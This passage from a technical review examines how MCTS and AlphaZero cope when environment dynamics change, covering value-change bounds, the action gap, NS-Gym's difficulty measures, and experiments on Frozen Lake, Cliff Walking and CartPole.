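Some totals at the edge of the lake are smaller. An agent in a corner that walks into a wall always stayed put before, and now does so two times out of three, which gives 2/3. But $\eta$ has to cover every state and action, so it is 4/3. (Pettet and colleagues also describe $\eta$ in words as a total over all states and actions together, but their formula and proof apply it to each pair separately.)

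### From probabilities to values

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward is larger than $R$ in absolute value, Pettet and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives

$$\big|Q_0^*(s,a)-Q_t^*(s,a)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof compares the two environments over episodes of increasing length. Let $\kappa_n$ be the largest difference between the old and new optimal values of any state when the episode ends after $n$ steps. When it ends after one step, only the immediate reward counts, and the rewards are the same in both environments, so $\kappa_1=0$.

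With $n$ steps left, the immediate rewards cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. Write $P$ and $V$ for the old environment and $P'$ and $V'$ for the new one. Adding and subtracting $\sum P'V$ splits the difference in two:

$$Q'_n-Q_n=\gamma\sum_{s'}P'(s')\big[V'_{n-1}(s')-V_{n-1}(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s')-P(s')\big]V_{n-1}(s').$$

The first sum is an average of value differences with $n-1$ steps left, so its size is at most $\kappa_{n-1}$. The second sum is the effect of landing in different states. No value exceeds $R+\gamma R+\gamma^2R+\dots=R/(1-\gamma)$, and the changes in probability add up to at most $\eta$, so this sum is at most $\eta R/(1-\gamma)$. A state is worth as much as its best action, and if no action value moves by more than some amount, neither does the highest one. Hence

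$$\kappa_n\le\gamma\Big(\kappa_{n-1}+\frac{\eta R}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Applying this repeatedly from zero gives a geometric series,

$$\frac{\gamma\eta R}{1-\gamma}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\gamma\eta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the largest value a state could have, and the other from counting the effect of the change again at every step. Without discounting, both factors are infinite. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) proves a version of the bound for undiscounted problems with a goal, but it requires each environment to have a policy that is certain to reach the goal, and a slippery lake with holes may not have one.

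### What the bound gives for Frozen Lake

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=4/3$ and $R=1$, the bound is 13,200. The only reward in Frozen Lake is a single 1 at the goal, so optimal values lie between 0 and 1 and can't change by more than 1. Pettet and colleagues admit that the bound is loose, and here it is too loose to be informative. It does show that the limit is proportional to $\eta$ and grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.9 would reduce it to 120.

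Much of the excess comes from allowing for a reward of 1 at every step, which would make a state worth up to 100. States are actually worth between 0 and 1, and using this range makes the second sum in the proof far smaller. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so at worst a probability of 2/3 moves from an outcome worth 1 to an outcome worth 0. After discounting, this reduces the value by 0.66. Adding the same loss at every step still gives $0.66/(1-0.99)$, or 66.

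The remaining excess comes from the repeated adding. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the classic result behind such bounds, which limits how much the value of one fixed policy can differ between two environments. They point out that the usual proof lets the same share of probability go astray afresh at each step, which soon amounts to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\eta/2)^t$, which for the slippery lake means a third after one step and a ninth after two. For rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, the value difference is then at most

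$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta/2)}.$$

With the same $\gamma$ and $\eta$ as before, the classic bound is 6,600 and the new bound is 98.5, where the highest possible value is 100.

Lobel and Parr show that no better bound of this kind exists by constructing a case that reaches it. Before the change, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. After the change, each step has a probability of $\eta/2$ of leading to a state that gives no reward. If $\eta$ is only 0.02, the value drops from 100 to about 50. The guarantee is even weaker for a planner with an outdated simulator, because Lobel and Parr show that the best plan for the wrong environment can lose up to twice the value difference.

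A better proof wouldn't fix the Frozen Lake calculation either, because $\eta$ doesn't depend on where the holes are. In a corridor five moves from the goal, with holes on both sides, an agent's position is worth 0.96 while the ice is safe and about 0.01 once all three directions are equally likely, even with the best possible play. Without the holes, the same ice would only delay the agent, and if the trip took 30 moves on average, the position would still be worth at least 0.75. The value of $\eta$ is 4/3 in both cases.

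### The action gap

A wrong value does no harm unless it changes a decision. Suppose the change moves every action value by at most $\varepsilon$. The old best action may lose $\varepsilon$ and its closest rival may gain $\varepsilon$, so the old best action is certain to stay best if it led by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the door example, going forward led by 0.4 before the door closed, so it was certain to stay best if no value changed by 0.2 or more. Closing the door lowers one value by 0.425, so that guarantee no longer applies.

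Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this argument to explain why agents often act almost perfectly while their value estimates are still very inaccurate. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives a recent version of the result, in which the loss at a single decision is at most twice the error, and is zero if the gap is large enough.

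*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that choosing the wrong action does little harm when its value is close to the best action's, so the harmful mistakes occur where that gap is about as large as the estimation error. The paper also warns that even an action far worse than the best one may look best if it leads into a region where all the value estimates are too high.

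To see how the gap affects performance, suppose a door sticks, so that each attempt to go through succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. With a discount factor of 0.95, continuing to try is worth $0.9q/(1-0.95(1-q))$, and the detour is still worth 0.5. An agent with the old policy always keeps trying.

| Chance that the door opens | $\eta$ | Value of the old policy | Best possible value | Loss from the old policy |
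|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The old policy remains optimal until the door fails about 94 per cent of the time, then loses all its value as the failure rate rises to 100 per cent. Pettet and colleagues tested an old CartPole policy that also held up under a moderate increase in gravity but collapsed when gravity increased further, though an upper limit on the score may have hidden smaller losses.

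The table also shows that an upper bound can be a poor forecast. *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (2026), which uses tree search to pack parcels whose mix of sizes varies, bounds the performance gap by a constant times the distance between two distributions. It concludes that a larger distance "can lead to a proportionally larger drop in performance". But the bound also allows no drop at all, and the table shows none for $\eta$ up to almost 1.9.

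Performance collapses if the agent's route depends on one door, or if most decisions along it have similar gaps, because everything then fails at about the same time. If the gaps differ widely between states, the decisions go wrong one after another and performance declines gradually. Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a nonzero gap of at most $t$ is no more than $c\,t^{\zeta}$. For two actions, he proves that the average loss from acting on values with error $e$ is at most proportional to $e^{1+\zeta}$, so with $\zeta=1$, halving the error reduces this limit to a quarter. In his test on a chain of 500 states, the value error shrank like $0.95^k$ over $k$ rounds of computation, while the loss shrank roughly like $0.95^{1.85k}$. At these rates, fifty rounds would cut the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

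An agent knows the old gap, $\psi_0$, but not the new one, $\psi_t$. Pettet and colleagues prove that $\psi_t\le\psi_0+2\varepsilon$ and then use this upper limit as if it guaranteed a gap of that size. If that were valid, an agent relying entirely on its old values would choose correctly after any change, which the closed door disproves. The safe figure is the lower limit, $\psi_0-2\varepsilon$, and it guarantees something only when it is positive. (The mistake doesn't affect their Theorem 2, a condition for mixing old values with a search, because that uses the new gap directly.)

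Training can also widen the gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changes the usual learning update to lower the values of inferior actions without changing which action is best, and reports much better performance from approximate values. The wider gap protects against estimation errors, but it would probably be a handicap if the best action actually changed, because the search would need more evidence to switch to the new one.

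### Why a large η need not mean a hard problem

A very small $\eta$ can change which route is best. Suppose the short route to a goal takes 20 moves along the edge of a drop, a safe route takes 30, and the discount factor is 0.99. The short route is worth 0.83 and the safe one 0.75. If the edge becomes slightly slippery, so that each move carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a fatal fall, $\eta$ is only 0.05, but the value of the short route falls to 0.50. An agent that keeps using it gets 0.25 less than it would on the safe route, whereas the agent with the sticking door lost nothing even though $\eta$ was 1.8.

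Closing a passage raises $\eta$ to 2 whether the passage is on the only route to the goal or leads to an unused corner. Averaging over states and actions would at least distinguish a local change from a general one. *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (2025) uses such an average to estimate the distance between environments from transitions the search has already sampled, and corrects for the search trying some actions more often than others.

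An average can be just as misleading. Moving the upper gap of the maze from the left end of its wall to the right alters four of roughly 200 combinations of state and action, each by 2, for an average of 0.04. If the whole floor instead becomes slippery, so that the agent slips sideways 10 per cent of the time, nearly every combination changes by 0.2. The average change is about five times larger for the slippery floor, but only the moved gap leaves an agent following the old policy pushing against a wall.

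In that example, the best route from the start is 14 moves long both before and after the gap shifts, so the starting square keeps its value of 0.51. Only the values of the individual actions change. Comparing state values at the start would therefore not reveal the problem.

$\eta$ is almost useless for deterministic physics with continuous states. A tiny increase in CartPole's gravity gives the pole a slightly different speed after the next step. The old and new next states are then different points, however close together, so $\eta$ jumps to its maximum of 2, the same value it has at fifty times normal gravity. $\eta$ does vary on Frozen Lake, but even there, the best agent's score in Pettet and colleagues' tests fell from 0.83 to 0.59 and then rose to 0.94 as $\eta$ grew from 0.33 to 1.33.

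### The two measures in NS-Gym

Keplinger and colleagues would ideally measure the difficulty of a change by its regret, which is the return of the best policy for the new environment minus the return of the best policy for the old one, both measured in the new environment. Because the best new policy is usually unknown, NS-Gym offers two substitutes, one that compares the models and one that compares performance. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the same distinction as its main division.

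The PAMCTS-Bound, which Keplinger and colleagues name after Pettet and colleagues' search method, compares the models by the largest change in any single probability, rather than the sum that defines $\eta$. For the change from safe ice to three equally likely directions, it is 2/3. It has most of the weaknesses of $\eta$ and can also understate a change that is spread over many outcomes. Keplinger and colleagues give a value of 0.1 both when the chance of moving as intended on Frozen Lake falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and when it rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although less slippery ice should make the lake easier to cross.

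NS-Gym calculates ensemble regret by running a set of policies that work well in the original environment and subtracting their average reward before the change from their average reward afterwards. A negative number means that the policies got worse, which is the opposite of the usual sign for regret. The measure reflects where the change happened and how much it matters to those policies. But it compares their performance with how they did before, rather than with the best performance possible after the change, and the result depends on which policies are in the set.

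The table shows both measures for the examples above. The ensemble contains only the best old policy, and returns are discounted, whereas NS-Gym adds up rewards without discounting. The maze in the last row starts with its upper gap on the right and its lower gap on the left, and then a second gap opens at the left end of the upper wall.

| Change | Largest change in a probability | Ensemble regret | True regret |
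|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens only 10% of the time | 0.9 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Edge of the drop becomes slippery | 0.025 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Upper gap moves to the other end | 1 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| New opening halves the route from 28 moves to 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |

With the sticking door, ensemble regret shows a sizeable loss although the old policy is still the best one available, because the door makes the problem harder for every agent. Ensemble regret is zero with the new opening because the old route still works, so the measure does not reflect the much shorter route that now exists.

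NS-Gym users can calculate the true regret if they know the best policy for the changed environment. For a maze of this size, an ordinary computer can find that policy almost instantly. In larger problems, finding it may require training a new agent, which reusing the old network was meant to avoid.

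## Experiments with changed physics and slippery ground

Two sets of experiments directly compare AlphaZero with plain MCTS after a change in the dynamics. In the first, by Pettet and colleagues, plain MCTS did far better on slippery ground and AlphaZero did far better at balancing a pole. In the second, by Keplinger and colleagues, AlphaZero easily outperformed plain MCTS at walking beside a cliff, a task it had done badly on in the first set. Both sets use small, standard test problems, and much of the disagreement between them comes from how the experimenters set up those problems.

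### Both searches with a current simulator

Pettet and colleagues trained an AlphaZero network on the original version of each environment, then changed the dynamics. They gave both AlphaZero and plain Monte Carlo tree search a simulator of the new version, so only AlphaZero's network was out of date. They also tested a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which learned action values in the original environment and acts on them without search, so its score measures how well an old policy does by itself.

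They used four environments:

- In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 2,500. The change is stronger gravity or a heavier pole.
- Frozen Lake is a three-by-three grid with two holes, and the ice becomes slippery only after the change.
- Cliff Walking is a grid of 4 by 12 squares with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and a cliff between them. After the change, the agent sometimes slides one square down, towards the cliff.
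- In Lunar Lander, the change is wind.

Retraining was slow even for problems this small. Updating the existing AlphaZero network took nearly nine hours in CartPole, about 65 minutes in Frozen Lake with 100 processes generating data in parallel, and 1.7 hours in Cliff Walking with 60 processes.

The search budgets ran from 25 to 300 simulations per move in CartPole, 25 to 5,000 in Frozen Lake, 25 to 1,000 in Cliff Walking and 10 to 200 in Lunar Lander. The main results table gives one score per method and no budget. Each score appears to be an average over all the budgets. Pettet and colleagues ran 30 CartPole episodes at each of six budgets, 180 in total, and the CartPole averages are multiples of 1/180 (to within rounding) but not of 1/30. The error bars for Frozen Lake also fit roughly 1,000 episodes, while a single budget had 100. If the scores are averages over all the budgets, they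 mix weak searches with strong ones. That would explain why AlphaZero averages only 1,920 steps at a gravity of 50, although Pettet and colleagues report that it reaches the maximum there with enough simulations.

### On the ice and beside the cliff

| Environment and change | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN | Old route without search (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no slipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
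| Moves as intended 83% of the time | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.81 |
| 63% | 0.560 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.53 |
| 43% | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.260 | 0.24 |
| 33% | 0.866 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.13 |
| Cliff Walking, no sliding | 0.869 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.88 |
| Slides down 10% of the time | 0.700 | 0.270 | 0.291 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.459 | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.173 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.02 |

The last column gives a calculated expected score, not an experimental result, for an agent that follows the shortest route for the original environment and never searches. For Cliff Walking, the calculation assumes a reward of $0.99^n$ for reaching the goal after $n$ moves, which gives the reported 0.88 for the 13-move route along the edge.

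AlphaZero's scores closely match this column at every level of slipping. Its simulator had the correct dynamics, and at the higher budgets it ran thousands of simulations per move, but it did no better than an agent that blindly follows the old route.

On the ice, a much better policy is to make only moves that cannot end in a hole. The start is the top left square, the goal is the bottom right, and the holes are in the middle of the top row and at the left end of the bottom row. An agent that walks down from the start can slip sideways into the hole on its right. If it walks left into the wall instead, it either stays put or slips down towards the goal. Every square has a safe move of this kind, so an agent that makes only safe moves always gets across if it has enough time. The safe crossing takes about 21 moves on average when all three directions are equally likely. When each sideways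 slip has only an 8 per cent chance, it takes about 160, which is too slow to be worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.99. This probably explains why plain MCTS scored worst on moderately slippery ice and improved as the ice got more slippery.

Pettet and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero did badly in Frozen Lake because it evaluates positions with the old network, while plain MCTS uses rollouts in the current environment. The old values don't seem bad enough to explain the failure. In the original environment, the start is worth 0.97 and the square below it 0.98. One step of lookahead using these values and the correct dynamics for the most slippery ice gives 0.64 for walking down and 0.96 for walking into the wall, which is the safer move. The same calculation picks a safe move on every other square of the direct route. In Cliff Walking, two steps of lookahead on the old values are enough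 for the agent to climb away from the edge.

A stale policy prior is a more likely cause, and Pettet and colleagues point to it in Cliff Walking, where they say AlphaZero's search favours the actions that were best in the original environment. They set the exploration constant to 50 for both searches. In AlphaZero this constant multiplies the prior, and no return in Frozen Lake or Cliff Walking exceeds 1. With a prior of 0.99 for the old move and 0.01 for the safe one, the break-even point, estimated from the work of Grill and colleagues, is $(2\times50\times0.98/0.32)^2$, or roughly 94,000 simulations. Even a prior of 0.7 against 0.1 would need about 35,000, and AlphaZero never had more than 5,000.

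The same constant did less harm to plain MCTS. It spreads the simulations almost evenly over the actions, but this implementation of MCTS then picks the action with the highest average return, whereas AlphaZero normally picks the one with the most visits. The explanation is still an inference, but a rerun with a smaller constant could test it. If it is correct, the results on slippery ground are good evidence that a stale prior can disable a search, but they give little indication of how much damage stale values do.

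Plain MCTS was not especially good beside the cliff either. With a 30 per cent chance of sliding, it scored 0.173, while an agent that climbs to the top row, walks along it and steps back up after every slide would score about 0.45. Plain MCTS's lead over AlphaZero falls from 0.43 at the smallest change to 0.38 and then 0.16 as the change grows, because plain MCTS gets worse while AlphaZero is already close to zero.

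### Stronger gravity and heavier poles

| Gravity (m/s²) | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN | AlphaZero's lead over MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (original) | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 | 1,557 |
| 20 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 | 1,361 |
| 50 | 779 | 1,920 | 22 | 1,142 |
| 500 | 112 | 626 | 7 | 515 |

In CartPole, the search corrected the old network. At a gravity of 50, the DDQN dropped the pole after 22 steps on average, while AlphaZero kept it up for 1,920. The two have different networks, so the comparison is only approximate, but the search probably explains at least part of such a large difference.

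Several features of CartPole probably help AlphaZero. A centred, upright pole is a good state under any gravity, so the old value network may still rank states in the right order even though the old actions are too slow. Discounted returns go up to 100 here, so an exploration constant of 50 dominates them far less. A falling pole also ends the episode within a few simulated steps, so the search soon finds true evidence against a bad action. Plain MCTS is weak at CartPole even without a change, because a random player soon drops the pole whichever way the first push went.

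The tests with a heavier pole are harder to interpret:

| Pole mass (kg) | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| 1.0 | 893 | 1,340 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,250 |
| 1.3 | 904 | 1,346 | 475 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pettet and colleagues give the pole's mass in training as 0.1 kg in one place and 1.0 kg in another. The first figure is almost certainly right, because the scores for 0.1 kg are identical to those for normal gravity. An earlier version of the work, *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey, 2022), lists 1.0 kg as the default mass of the cart, which may explain the second figure. That version also mentions raising the maximum episode length from the default of 500 steps to 2,500. The DDQN scored exactly 500 in every episode at 1.0 kg, so that run seems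 to have kept the default limit.

The score of 2 for every method at 1.5 kg is probably a programming artefact. The standard CartPole program stores the combined mass of cart and pole as a separate number. If the experimenters changed only the pole's mass, the total stayed at 1.1 kg. The program's formula for the pole's acceleration then breaks down for pole masses above about 1.47 kg and produces enormous values, so the episode ends on the second step whatever the agent does. In the experiments by Keplinger and colleagues, episodes with the same pole mass can last hundreds of steps. The other rows would also have unrealistic physics, but the comparison between the two searches is still fair because both used the same faulty simulator.

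The Lunar Lander results provide no evidence about the effect of environment changes. AlphaZero never learned the task, even though Pettet and colleagues trained it for 96 hours with 90 parallel processes. It scored −286 without wind and about −253 in the strongest wind, while plain MCTS scored −77 and −119. The DDQN's score fell from 256 to 113, which is still well above the scores of search with a current simulator and at most 200 simulations.

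### Losing more and still winning

Pettet and colleagues also report scores for the unchanged environment, so their results show both how far each method's score fell and which method scored higher after the change. Both comparisons are needed because a method can lose most of its score and still beat the other.

| Test | Loss from AlphaZero's own original score | Loss from plain MCTS's own original score | Ahead after the change |
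|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 33% as intended | 89% | 13% | Plain MCTS |
| Cliff Walking, 30% sliding | 99% | 80% | Plain MCTS |
| CartPole, gravity 50 | 20% | 8% | AlphaZero |
| CartPole, gravity 500 | 74% | 87% | AlphaZero |

At a gravity of 50, AlphaZero lost a larger share of its score than plain MCTS did but stayed far ahead, because it had lasted nearly three times as many steps before the change. The final score matters to someone choosing a method, while the size of the drop is more useful for studying how a change affects a network trained before it.

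Whether the gap widens as the change grows depends on the test and on how the gap is measured. In Frozen Lake, plain MCTS's lead grows steadily from 0 to 0.75. In Cliff Walking, the gap appears at once and then narrows in points, but the ratio of the two scores keeps growing, from 2.6 to about 14. In CartPole, AlphaZero's lead, measured in steps, shrinks by two thirds, while the ratio doubles from 2.8 to 5.6. Most of these patterns reflect the limits of the scale, since no score can go below zero and the maximum of 2,500 steps hides any difference between agents that would have balanced the pole for longer.

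### The NS-Gym results

Keplinger and colleagues tested the same two searches, among others, with their NS-Gym toolkit. In the main experiments, the dynamics change once, after the agent's first move. Both searches plan with a simulator of the current dynamics if the agent is notified of the change, and with the original simulator otherwise.

Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking share their names with environments used by Pettet and colleagues but differ in the details. In Frozen Lake, the agent initially moves as intended on the ice 70 per cent of the time. Cliff Walking starts without slipping. The agent gets −1 for each ordinary step, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start. The episode then continues, for up to 200 steps. In Bridge, a third grid, the agent also starts with a 70 per cent chance of moving as intended. It has to cross a narrow path between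 holes, and it gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling in.

| Environment after the change | MCTS, old simulator | AlphaZero, old simulator | MCTS, current simulator | AlphaZero, current simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 40% as intended | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Bridge, 60% | −0.18 | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.80 |
| Bridge, 80% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Frozen Lake, 40% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
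| Frozen Lake, 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Frozen Lake, 80% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Cliff Walking, 40% | −1,594 | −544 | −1,768 | −588 |
| Cliff Walking, 60% | −1,217 | 7 | −1,163 | 0 |
| Cliff Walking, 80% | −774 | 64 | −847 | 63 |
| CartPole, pole mass 1.0 | 601 | 441 | 634 | 231 |
| CartPole, pole mass 1.5 | 641 | 273 | 679 | 902 |

AlphaZero is clearly ahead in Cliff Walking and mostly ahead in Bridge. The two methods are close in Frozen Lake, and neither is consistently ahead in CartPole. Keplinger and colleagues don't report scores for these searches in the unchanged environments, so the table shows which method scores higher but not how far either method's score fell. It also doesn't show a trend with the size of the change in Frozen Lake and Bridge, because the change to 80 per cent makes those grids easier to cross.

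### Why the cliff results disagree

In NS-Gym, plain MCTS does no better with a current simulator than with an old one. Its score rises in five of the eleven rows, falls in five and stays the same in one, so the old simulator does not explain why it loses. AlphaZero keeps its large lead on the cliff task in both conditions.

The penalties for falling are a more likely reason. At the start of Cliff Walking, one of the four moves leads straight off the cliff. In NS-Gym, a random rollout near the edge can fall, return to the start and fall again, losing 100 points each time. Rollouts from a good first move and from a bad one can both lose hundreds of points this way, and this noise hides the difference between the moves. In the version by Pettet and colleagues, a fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, so luck can change a rollout's result by at most 1. In real play, the agent's average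 score of −1,594 in an episode of at most 200 steps means that it fell about 14 times.

The exploration constant probably makes this worse. Keplinger and colleagues set it to $\sqrt2$ for plain MCTS in every environment. After 1,000 simulations, an action that the search has tried only once gets a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln 1000}$, or 3.7 points. Unless the program rescales the returns, the search may never retry a good action whose first rollout happened to score several hundred points below the others, so $\sqrt2$ looks far too small for plain MCTS beside this cliff. AlphaZero had the opposite problem on the ice, where its constant of 50 was too large for returns between 0 and 1.

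AlphaZero scored almost the same there with either simulator, and its success with the old one also needs explaining. In the old simulator the ground isn't slippery, so the search has no reason to keep away from the edge. If the agent followed the edge and moved as intended 80 per cent of the time, it would fall roughly once per episode. AlphaZero's average of 64 means it fell at most once in about four episodes. The network seems to have already preferred a safer route before the change.

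AlphaZero may have learned to avoid the cliff edge during training. Its value network learns from the results of games it played, including their random moves, and the settings for Cliff Walking give random noise a weight of 75 per cent in the prior at the root. An agent that sometimes moves at random next to a cliff learns to keep its distance, even on firm ground. The DDQN, which scored −287 in the same test, learns values that assume the best action at every later step, and this favours the edge. If this inference is right, AlphaZero won because a preference learned in training happened to suit the new environment, not because its search adapted.

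The Bridge and Frozen Lake experiments differ from the first set in how the networks were trained. Pettet and colleagues trained their networks on ice without any slipping, so the learned route ran right past the holes. Keplinger and colleagues trained theirs on ice that was already slippery, and 60 or 80 per cent control should be fairly similar to the 70 per cent a network has learned to handle. In Bridge, plain MCTS is also hampered because most random walks on a narrow path end in a hole, whatever the first action. In Frozen Lake, both searches scored well below what was possible, since RATS, a more cautious search, scored 0.97 on the least slippery ice.

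The two searches also had different simulation budgets in some environments. In Cliff Walking, plain MCTS had 1,000 simulations per move and AlphaZero had 300, so the budget can't explain AlphaZero's lead. In CartPole, AlphaZero had the larger budget, with 500 simulations to plain MCTS's 300. The two had equal budgets in Bridge and in Frozen Lake.

### How far to trust the small differences

Some of the error bars in the NS-Gym results are wrong or at least inconsistent. In Frozen Lake without notification, the published standard errors are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.29 for plain MCTS but 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for AlphaZero, although these success rates should have similar errors if the number of episodes is similar. When each episode scores either 0 or 1, the success rate determines the standard deviation, so the number of episodes can be calculated from the standard error. AlphaZero's error bars are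 what 100 episodes would give. Those for plain MCTS equal the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt3$, as if there had been three episodes, but three episodes can't produce an average of 0.11. The error bars for plain MCTS in Bridge have the same problem, and so do AlphaZero's there without notification.

If every result used 100 episodes, the correct standard errors for plain MCTS in Frozen Lake would be between 0.03 and 0.05. The largest difference between the two searches there, 0.53 against 0.39, would be about two standard errors, which is weak evidence in a table with this many comparisons. The leads in Cliff Walking and AlphaZero's lead in Bridge at 60 per cent are far too large for this sampling error to matter.

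The CartPole results remain puzzling even with correct error bars. At a pole mass of 1.5, plain MCTS leads AlphaZero by 641 to 273 without notification, but AlphaZero leads by 902 to 679 with it. The first lead is nearly seven standard errors and the second only a little over two. Notification hardly affects plain MCTS, so the reversal is almost entirely due to the change in AlphaZero's score. At a pole mass of 1.0, however, notification lowers AlphaZero's score from 441 to 231. No simple explanation based on old networks accounts for why a correct simulator would hurt AlphaZero after the smaller change and help it after the larger one.

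The two searches are also hard to compare because their discount factors differ. Plain MCTS uses 0.5 in CartPole, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. It can avoid dropping the pole in the next few steps but gives little weight to the cart drifting towards the end of its track. AlphaZero uses 1, so it gives distant rewards full weight and depends much more on the network's estimates of them. Pettet and colleagues used 0.99 for both.

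### When the dynamics keep changing

Keplinger and colleagues also ran versions in which the dynamics change repeatedly during an episode, including the CartPole example in which the pole gains 0.1 units of mass per step.

| Environment | MCTS, old simulator | AlphaZero, old simulator | MCTS, current simulator | AlphaZero, current simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
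| Frozen Lake | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Cliff Walking | −908 | 76 | −847 | 78 |
| CartPole | 149 | 251 | 703 | 204 |

The clearest evidence in NS-Gym that an outdated simulator can severely hurt plain MCTS comes from CartPole with a pole that keeps getting heavier. Plain MCTS kept the pole up for an average of 703 steps when it received a new snapshot before every move, but only 149 with the original simulator. After 149 steps, the real pole is about 150 times as heavy as the simulated one. AlphaZero did slightly better with the old simulator than with the current one. Plain MCTS therefore won with the current simulator and AlphaZero with the old one, the reverse of what happened after the single change to a mass of 1.5.

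AlphaZero's perfect score in Bridge with the old simulator is also odd, because the agent's control gets 10 percentage points worse with every move, yet a current simulator reduced the score to 0.60. One possible explanation is that the search with the current simulator accounts for the slipping and takes a longer, safer route, while the ground keeps getting worse. Its simulator is a snapshot that leaves out future changes, so the search doesn't account for the benefit of moving quickly. With the old simulator, the search treats the ground as firm and heads straight for the nearest goal, so the agent may arrive before the slipping becomes serious.

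### Agents that learn during the change

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses NS-Gym to study a related problem, in which agents continue learning while three control tasks drift. In Mountain Car, for example, the car's engine gradually weakens. None of the agents uses tree search, so the results don't help to decide between AlphaZero and plain MCTS, but they do concern the same kind of stale value estimate. As the engine weakened, an ordinary deep Q-network kept values that were too high for parts of the environment, because its stored experience and weights still reflected the stronger engine.

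Their remedy makes the agent forget. At each update, it also picks random states $s'$ and moves the values of all actions there towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s',a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s',a)+\eta\,b.$$

Here $\eta$ is the forgetting rate, not the size of a change. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the baseline is zero, a value of 0.9 falls to 0.33 after 100 updates that include the state, provided no new experience refreshes it. Ordinary learning restores the values of states the agent still visits. The method needs no signal that anything has changed, but it erases correct values for states the agent hasn't visited for a while. Störck and colleagues bound the resulting error, and forgetting lowers this bound only if the old estimate may be further from the true value than the baseline is.

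Adding this decay improved the average return of the underlying learning method in all six changing environments, three of which were built with NS-Gym. But PPO, an older method, did better still in CartPole and Mountain Car. PPO keeps no store of old data and learns only from recent experience, so it trains on fewer outdated transitions.

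## Changed rules and unfamiliar opponents in board games

The rules of Go stay the same from one game to the next, but the opponent doesn't, and from one player's side the opponent is part of the environment. Let $f(s,a)$ be the position that the rules give after move $a$ in position $s$, and let $\mu(b\mid s)$ be the probability that the opponent answers position $s$ with move $b$. The next position in which the player has to choose is then $s'$ with probability

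$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b:\,f(f(s,a),b)=s'}\mu\big(b\mid f(s,a)\big).$$

A new opponent changes $\mu$, and therefore the transition function $P$, but not $f$. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to search for weaknesses. Fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent environment, in which a second program can learn the best way to beat that player.

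### How the search predicts the other player

AlphaZero's simulator contains the game's rules, $f$, but not the opponent's policy, $\mu$. The search uses its own network in place of $\mu$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as modeling the opponent with the agent's own policy and the roles reversed. The simulated replies can therefore be wrong against an unfamiliar opponent, even though every simulated position obeys the rules.

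Wrongly predicting an opponent's reply can be harmless. Suppose a move allows two replies, the first leaving the player a 0.8 chance of winning and the second 0.1. A search that gives 95 per cent of its simulations to the first reply rates the move at 0.765, which is far too high if the opponent plays the second. A search that examines both replies properly finds that the second is better for the opponent and rates the move at about 0.1. If the opponent then plays the first, the player is better off than expected. An unfamiliar opponent hurts the player mainly when the search has overlooked a strong reply or misjudged the position after it.

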